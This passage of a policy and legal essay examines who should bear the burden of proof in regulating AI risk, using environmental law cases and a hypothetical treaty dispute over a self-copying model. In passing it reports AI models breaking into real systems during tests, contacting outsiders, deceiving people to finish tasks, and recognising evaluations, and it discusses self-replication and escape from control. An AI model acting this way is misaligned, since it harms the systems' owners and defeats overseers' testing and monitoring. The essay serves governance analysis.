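In a 2022 survey of language researchers, over a third thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues add that these respondents put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. That figure seems to come from a separate survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median answer was 5 per cent. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38 per cent.

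According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent in September 2026, though he judged current models low-risk. This is one person's view, and people who expect disaster may be more likely to take such jobs. But he knows the systems, and his employer has no obvious interest in a high estimate.

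The experts in the River Uruguay case also disagreed, but about things that could have been measured, such as the speed of a current or the source of a chemical. Disagreements among experts on AI are often about which theory applies, so an average of their answers is not the kind of probability that the error-cost formula needs.

John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and colleagues criticise, draws the opposite lesson and would postpone regulation until regulators know more. An ambassador for Vanuatu answered a similar argument in the 1991 climate negotiations: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Which of them is right depends on whether regulators can learn enough before the harm occurs.

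In one respect, AI is easier to test than the underground explosions at Mururoa were. Nobody could rehearse those explosions elsewhere first, whereas a laboratory can run an AI model through the same situation thousands of times. But the model may behave differently in a rehearsal. When AISI replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested, so the results would look the same whether the models had become better behaved or better at detecting tests.

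The research is slow as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. That delay would hardly matter for a pulp mill with a working life of forty years, but it matters more for AI models, which are replaced much sooner.

### Evidence in the developer's hands

New Zealand had to argue about French test sites that its scientists had barely visited. Outsiders assessing AI are in a similar position, because developers hold the evidence, including the models, logs of what the models did and unpublished test results, and decide how much of it to share. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and changed none of their conclusions.

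A few weeks later, METR had far better access but less freedom to describe what it saw. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI speeds up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers move faster.

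That reason has no close parallel in the environmental cases. A court can publish a pulp mill's discharge records without endangering anyone. If an AI company's research records would help competitors build dangerous systems sooner, full disclosure could increase the risk it was supposed to reveal. But a company could give the same reason to protect its trade secrets, and a reader of the redacted version cannot tell which motive mattered more. Confidential inspection by a public body would serve both scrutiny and safety better than either secrecy or publication.

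Developers' control of the evidence is not quite complete. AISI, using models on its own computers, found the July incident. Developers also may not know what their records contain. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

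This supports one of the best arguments for reversal, that people look harder when they have to satisfy somebody else. But an outside evaluator's request prompted the search without any change in who bore the burden of proof.

The records cannot settle questions that nobody can answer. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. As at Mururoa, the argument from control of the evidence does not extend to such questions.

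#### What a developer could show

Like a factory operator, an AI developer cannot prove the absence of all risk, but it can present a structured argument that the remaining risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts this. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that monitoring would probably catch many failures. It also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

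Whether such an argument succeeds would depend on the standard of proof. If Anthropic had to show only that the risk from its July models was more likely low than not, it would probably have succeeded, because METR's reviewers agreed with it, but it would probably have failed if it had to show this by clear evidence. The company has also become less confident, and in August it raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the recent hacking incidents.

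Who bears the burden of proof could decide narrower questions. One of Anthropic's thresholds for concern is reached when AI's own contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company judged that its models had not reached it, but expressed less confidence in that assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's view would not be enough if a regulator had to prove the crossing, but it would be a serious problem for Anthropic if the company had to disprove it.

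### The price of stopping

Under the error-cost formula, stopping is the better choice when the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds *B* / (*B* + *H*), where *H* is the loss from a harmful activity. That threshold was 10 per cent for the factory, but extinction makes *H* so large that the threshold falls close to zero.

Suppose *B*, the loss from a needless halt to advanced AI, is $10 trillion in medicine, research and output, a little under a tenth of what the world produces in a year. If we value each of the 8 billion people alive at $1 million, a low figure by US regulators' standards, extinction costs $8,000 trillion. The threshold is 10 divided by 8,010, or about 0.12 per cent. The table adds a more expensive halt, a lesser catastrophe, and a version that also counts a thousand future people for each person alive today.

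| Loss from the catastrophe | Threshold if a needless halt costs $10 trillion | Threshold if it costs $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion (a severe but survivable catastrophe) | 9% | 50% |
| $8,000 trillion (everyone alive) | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| About $8 million trillion (future people too) | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

In the middle row, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is high enough to justify a halt that costs $10 trillion. If the halt costs $100 trillion, the AI specialists' 3 per cent justifies it but the superforecasters' estimate does not, so the answer depends on which experts one trusts. In the bottom row, every estimate in the surveys is far higher than it needs to be, and even a made-up figure would be high enough.

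The calculation assumes that stopping removes the danger. When Botnia's mill closes, its waste stops. When one AI company halts, its rivals may carry on, perhaps with its former customers and staff. Let *q* be the risk of catastrophe that remains after the halt. Stopping is then better only when

(*p* − *q*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Suppose the risk is 5 per cent if the company continues and 4.9 per cent if it alone stops. The expected loss is $400 trillion if it continues and slightly more, $401.5 trillion, if it stops: $392 trillion from the rivals' systems plus $9.5 trillion in lost benefits. If every leading developer stopped and the remaining risk fell to 1 per cent, the expected loss would drop to about $90 trillion.

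A very large *H* therefore favours whatever lowers the total risk, which may not be a halt. If the company that halts was more careful than those that overtake it, *q* could exceed *p*, and the enormous stakes would then weigh against the halt. Developers have an interest in making this argument, and all of them can make it at once, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the rival exists and is close behind. The argument is still sound, so a reversed burden is worth much more if it binds every leading developer.

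The tuna case had a mild version of this problem. Other countries' boats were also fishing the stock, but they would not necessarily have caught the tuna that Japan left in the sea.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If almost any probability is sufficient, the argument seems to forbid almost anything. The philosopher Neil Manson compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager in a 2002 article on the precautionary principle. Pascal thought that an infinite reward made belief in God a good bet at any odds. The usual reply is that a different god might punish the bettor. Manson similarly replied that someone with enough imagination can describe how the precaution itself might lead to catastrophe. For example, a halt to AI might leave the world without a vaccine it needs in the next pandemic.

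In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who feared that the particle collider at CERN, near Geneva, would create black holes and destroy the Earth. The court held that, however great the feared damage, she still had to give a coherent account of how the experiments could cause it. That seems right, and it shows that a tribunal can take an extreme harm seriously and still require evidence.

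AI passes that test more easily than the collider did. Physicists could answer that cosmic rays had been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. There is no comparable natural evidence that AI is safe. There is also an account of how AI could cause the harm, and researchers have now observed parts of it, such as AI systems deceiving people to complete a task.

Cass Sunstein, who criticizes strong precaution, makes an exception for catastrophes. McGinnis relies on Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* to oppose AI regulation, but Druzin and colleagues point out that the same book contains an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". When people face a potentially catastrophic risk and cannot assign probabilities to it, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety and asks for less evidence than usual. He still wants regulators to choose the cheapest means that will work, and in later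 writing he stresses that precautions can themselves create catastrophic risks.

Druzin and colleagues are right that this principle would justify regulating AI, but it gives less support to reversing the burden of proof. A margin of safety is a kind of insurance, and governments can provide it by funding independent tests or requiring a reliable way to shut systems down. Sunstein's principle would favour making developers prove safety only if cheaper measures were inadequate.

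The more radical maximin rule tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities altogether. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who followed it could never cross a street, because a car might hit them. Gardiner's restricted version avoids this objection because it is meant for cases without reliable probabilities, and people know roughly how dangerous it is to cross a street.

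AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions better than others. Reliable probabilities are certainly missing. But his rule applies only if people care little about the gains they give up, and a patient who hopes that AI will find a treatment in time cares a great deal. Maximin also requires a safe option. If one country halts its developers while others continue, extinction is the worst outcome whether it halts or not, so maximin favors neither choice. It clearly favors a halt only if the halt would be worldwide and would last.

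So the objection defeats the crudest argument, which relies only on the stakes. It doesn't defeat a more modest argument that requires a credible account of how the harm could occur, some observed evidence for it, and a precaution that lowers the total risk. But even this argument can't be settled by calculation. With a threshold of 0.12 per cent, a government would need to know whether the risk is 0.1 or 0.2 per cent, and no survey or test can measure it that precisely.

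### The sceptics' case

Other critics object mainly to the argument's assumptions about AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is much slower. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

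If they are right, two premises of the argument for reversal are weaker. Societies would see smaller failures before any very large one, so scientific evidence might arrive in time. And a system that excels at mathematics may remain mediocre at the improvised, unverifiable work that taking control of a society would presumably involve. This is fairly consistent with METR's view that the risk is low because the systems' abilities are limited.

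The slowness of organisations is only partly reassuring, though, because it also slows their defences. AISI, whose job is to study these dangers, admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Its general security monitoring detected the July incident from unusual traffic, after the agents had contacted outsiders.

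Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into institutional reform and into society's resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. In the formula, resilience lowers *H* instead of *p*. Unlike a reversed burden, it doesn't require anyone to prove anything about a model first, since a hospital with good backups is safer whichever company's model attacks it. It also protects against models developed in countries that refuse to regulate. It is limited in the most extreme cases, because it is hard to say what backup would help against a system that had escaped human control entirely.

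## One AI dispute under different rules of proof

Suppose a treaty bans AI systems that copy themselves to outside computers without authorisation, and makes each state responsible for breaches by developers on its territory. A hosting company in state A finds a powerful model running on servers that someone rented with a stolen bank card. The model belongs to a developer in state B. A claims the model copied itself there, while B claims a thief stole it. After hearing experts from both sides, the judges think A's account is 35 per cent likely. The developer's logs would probably show how the copy got out, but B holds them and has not produced them.

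A ban like this is an AI red line, an agreed prohibition on a specified AI behaviour, capability or use. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight colleagues, lists self-replication first among possible red lines. They want red lines to cover well-defined behaviour that nearly everyone would find unacceptable.

No such treaty now exists. If one did, the International Court of Justice could hear a dispute about it only if both states had consented, either in the treaty or in a special agreement after the dispute arose, as the United Kingdom and Albania did in 1948. The example assumes that A and B consented in the treaty.

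### The ordinary burden and a lower standard

Under the ordinary burden, A must prove that the model copied itself. It loses whether the standard of proof is 0.5 or 0.75, because the 35 per cent probability is below both. If states brought twenty cases of this strength, the accused states would win all twenty, including about seven in which the accusation was true. A state also benefits under this rule from hiding its logs or letting its developers keep few of them. *Pulp Mills* recognised a duty to cooperate in providing evidence, but B would face no set penalty for ignoring it.

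The court could leave the burden on A and lower the standard of proof. A would still lose under Greenwood's standard in *Pulp Mills*, more likely than not, because it needs a standard below 35 per cent. If the standard were 25 per cent, A would win all twenty cases, including about thirteen in which the model had not copied itself.

Whether thirteen wrong findings are acceptable depends on the remedy. An innocent developer loses little if the court orders an inspection, but it could lose much more if other states respond with sanctions. A low standard of proof also encourages harassment, because a state could damage a foreign competitor with an accusation that is probably false.

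### Evidence that B withholds

The court could also keep the burden and the standard as they are but let A rely on indirect evidence, as it did in its first contentious case, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). Two British destroyers had hit mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The court held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof. But because such control often leaves the injured state without direct evidence, the court allowed that state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

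Those inferences were strong. Albania had watched the strait so closely that its forces fired towards two British cruisers that May. The court's experts estimated that laying the mines took at least two hours and brought the minelaying ships within about 500 metres of the shore. They sent out an unlit motor boat on a moonless night, and observers at an Albanian lookout post saw and heard it. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

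A journal's editorial comment, *Corfu Channel Case*, suggested that admitting this kind of evidence had "the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". That seems too strong. The court also required the inferences to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", so Albania would have won if the evidence had been evenly balanced.

A would therefore need more than B's silence. It might show that the developer monitors all outgoing traffic and that a file as large as the model would take hours to leave. That would suggest the developer knows how the copy got out, though not that the model moved itself. Experts could also run the model again under the same conditions, much as the naval experts did with the boat, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

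#### What a refusal proves

*Corfu Channel* is less helpful to A on the refusal itself. Britain withheld some of its naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain. B could also plead secrecy for logs that reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses. The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in *Timurtaş v. Turkey* (2000), holding that a government's failure to submit information that only it has can support the allegations against it.

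How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states would also refuse. Of 1,000 cases like this one, 350 would be real breaches and 650 would be thefts. If states refused to produce the logs in 90 per cent of the breaches (315 refusals) and, to protect secrets, in 60 per cent of the thefts (390 refusals), a refusal would raise the probability of a breach only from 35 to 45 per cent. A would still lose at both standards.

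If states refused in only three out of ten thefts, the probability would rise to 62 per cent, and A would win at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. If they refused in one out of ten, it would rise to 83 per cent, and A would win at both thresholds. Even 83 per cent would probably not satisfy the stricter test in *Corfu Channel*.

The court can influence these numbers. If it offers to have independent experts read the logs in private, an innocent state has less reason to refuse, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a breach. Private inspection also reduces the main danger of this rule, that A might sue mainly to see a competitor's secrets. *Treaty-Following AI* lists intrusive monitoring among the likely obstacles to agreements on advanced AI, and a state that expected its rivals to read its developers' logs might not join one.

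#### Facts that B can prove more easily

Seven months after *Pulp Mills*, the court held in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2010) that the ordinary rule is not absolute and that the burden of proof depends partly on the type of fact to be proved. Congo had arrested and expelled Diallo, a Guinean businessman.

The judges reasoned that a claimant can hardly prove that officials failed to do something, whereas officials who followed the procedure can usually produce a document. Congo lost on whether it had told Diallo why it was arresting him, because it had no document showing that it had. The judges rejected Guinea's claim that his guards had threatened to kill him, since Guinea had no evidence of the threats.

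In the AI case, *Diallo* helps A show that the transfer was "without authorisation". A cannot prove that nobody at the developer approved the transfer, but the developer could easily produce an approval if it had one. *Diallo* is less useful on whether the model copied itself, because there A alleges that something happened, not that B failed to do something. A could reply that keeping network logs is as routine as recording an arrest. This argument does not depend on precaution, so the court could accept it without departing from *Pulp Mills*.

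### A burden that shifts after a prima facie case

The treaty might require B to answer once A has made a prima facie case. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) lists this as one of three standards of proof in the court's case law. Evidence that meets this standard counts as conclusive unless the other party rebuts it.

In the milder version of this rule, only the task of producing evidence shifts to B. A wins if B says nothing. If B gives a credible answer, such as a police report of the theft, A must still prove its case, and at 35 per cent it loses under both standards. Neither standard determines whether A made a prima facie case, because judges assess that on A's evidence alone, while the 35 per cent also reflects B's answer.

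In the stronger version, the burden of proof itself shifts to B, which must prove that the model did not copy itself. The judges think there is a 65 per cent chance that it did not, so B succeeds if the standard of proof is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.75.

Most of the errors under this rule would come from setting the threshold badly. If it is too high, A cannot meet it without the logs, and the court misses breaches. If it is too low, A needs very little evidence to force B to defend itself. A could fake that evidence, because the suspicious copy is on servers in A's territory. B's experts should therefore be able to examine those servers, just as the court's experts examine the logs.

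### Full reversal

With a fully reversed burden, B must prove from the start that no breach occurred. B wins if the standard of proof is 0.5 and loses if it is 0.75, just as when the burden shifts to B after a prima facie case. At 0.5, reversal might not lead B to disclose the logs, because B can win without them. At 0.75, B needs better evidence, and the logs are the obvious source.

| Rule | Standard of 0.5 | Standard of 0.75 |
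|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden | B wins | B wins |
| Lower standard of proof | Does not apply: A wins at any standard below 0.35 | Does not apply |
| Inference from B's refusal | A wins if fewer than about 48% of innocent states would refuse | A wins if fewer than about 16% would refuse |
| B must answer a prima facie case | B wins if it gives a credible answer | B wins if it gives a credible answer |
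| B must disprove a prima facie case | B wins | A wins |
| Full reversal | B wins | A wins |

Full reversal differs from the shifting burden mainly by letting A begin without evidence. A could name any developer in B and demand proof that none of its models had ever copied itself. Even complete logs might not prove this, because a model able to copy itself out might also be able to alter them.

Harassing accusations would therefore be easiest to make under this rule. States with leading developers would expect to be accused most often, so they would have the strongest reason to stay out of the treaty. If they did, the rule could not be used to catch breaches by the developers it was written for.

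### Changing the claim

#### A failure of due diligence

A could claim instead that B failed to exercise due diligence. The 35 per cent then matters much less, because B may have been careless in either case, whether the model copied itself or a thief took it. Suppose that, six months earlier, a testing institute published an experiment in which the same model tried to copy itself. If B's regulator never asked the developer about it, B disregarded what the Seabed opinion calls plausible indications of potential risks.

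The judges might put the chance that the regulator did nothing at 80 per cent, based on its public records. A would then win under the ordinary burden at both standards of proof. Reversing the burden would matter only if nobody could tell what the regulator had done. Even then, A might win under *Diallo* without reversal, since a regulator that made enquiries should have a record of them.

Britain won *Corfu Channel* in a similar way. It proved that Albania knew about the mines and had not warned approaching ships, although it never proved who laid them.

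As in the seabed example, A would get no compensation unless it also proved causation by showing that proper checks would have kept the model from getting out. The likely error is to excuse a state that filed the right papers but did not check carefully, and a state could exploit this by staging inspections for the record.

#### A request for provisional measures

If A asks for provisional measures, the judges ask whether irreparable damage might occur before the final judgment. The standards of 0.5 and 0.75 do not apply, because the judges are not yet deciding whether B broke the treaty. A 35 per cent chance that a model has already escaped would probably justify an order to preserve the logs, since the order would burden B little and protect evidence that could otherwise disappear.

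An order to disconnect the model from outside networks would be harder to obtain. Thousands of businesses might depend on the model, and the judges would want some reason to expect another escape. They would be likely to err by ordering a needless shutdown or by ordering one too late. The tuna order took about a month, and a model that copies itself could spread very widely in that time. A state might also time its request to spoil a competitor's product launch. The treaty could discourage this by making the requesting state pay for the shutdown if its accusation proved false.

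### Permission before deployment

Under a permission system, the developer would have had to satisfy a regulator before deploying the model. This is an administrative burden, like the one the London Protocol places on a port that wants to dump mud. A would have to prove only that the developer had no permit, or that B had issued one without the required tests.

This has practical advantages over all the courtroom rules. The developer must gather evidence before anything goes wrong, and it shows its secrets to one regulator instead of a rival state. No government has to accuse another. But B's regulator may want B's developers to succeed, and the rule would also have to cover models that developers use only internally.

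The standard of proof might also be impossible to meet. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests and the model never copies itself. The developer can then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model copies itself in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs. If customers start a million tasks a day, the model could still copy itself in almost 300 of them. The claim also assumes that the tests resemble real use, although some users will deliberately look for prompts that make the model misbehave.

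Some supporters of red lines accept this consequence. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that once regulators have defined a red line precisely enough, developers must prove their systems will not cross it. It concedes that many developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "probably" cannot do so, and would have them redesign their systems. It compares them to nuclear operators, who must prove accidents are extremely unlikely before starting a reactor.

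The comparison is fair as an argument about what safety requires. But it will be hard to persuade a country to join a treaty that in effect bans its main AI products.

A less demanding standard is possible. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* places the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross red lines, but would accept rigorous experiments as well as mathematical proofs. That range is very wide, because many developers could supply experiments but nobody can yet prove anything about the behaviour of a whole large language model.

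For self-copying, a developer might prove something about its computers instead of its model, for example that its network blocks any transfer large enough to contain the model. Inspectors could check this much more easily than they could predict the model's behaviour. This approach would not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Who must prove what in the actual proposals

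The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known campaign for red lines, was launched in September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms", but it does not specify who must prove a breach or compliance. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

In its longer explanation, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the campaign favours national regulators that license advanced systems and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. Such a body might obtain B's logs without a lawsuit. The campaign does not endorse particular red lines, but its examples include a ban on systems "capable of" replicating themselves without explicit human authorisation.

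Under that wording, A would no longer have to prove that the model copied itself, only that it could. The developer's own test results might be enough to prove that. The ban might also cover many models that have never escaped, so developers would have a reason not to run the tests.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes further than any of the courtroom rules. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Statement, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would keep the ban until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable.

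This effectively reverses the burden of proof, because the ban continues while the science is unsettled. But no developer can meet that burden alone. A company with an excellent safety argument would still have to wait for most scientists to agree and for the public to support the project. The statement also doesn't specify who decides when there is a consensus, so a government could declare one early or deny one indefinitely. World Trade Organization law lets a government rely on a respected scientific minority to justify a restriction, whereas under this statement a large enough minority could keep the ban in place.

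*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), endorsed by labour, religious and AI safety groups, contains a similar ban. Its text, as published in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, also calls for review before development of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious". It opposes systems designed to be able to self-replicate. B's developer could answer that it never designed its model to do so, and A would then have to argue about what the developer intended.

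In September 2026, 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Kenya and Singapore, asked for less in a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could enable verification. Mandatory testing would produce evidence, but the leaders did not propose that a model must pass before its developer may deploy it.

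The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 assigns no burden of proof and is closer to due diligence than to proof of safety. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to disclosing known risks and building ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All signatories commit to sharing information about incidents, and governments recognise a need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

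The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The Dutch government's version, dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, so they would probably be even less willing to join a treaty that made them prove their models safe.

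If A and B had only the Paris Call, A could ask B to share information about the incident and remind the developer of its promise to disclose known risks. B could still refuse to share the logs, and no court could hold that against it.
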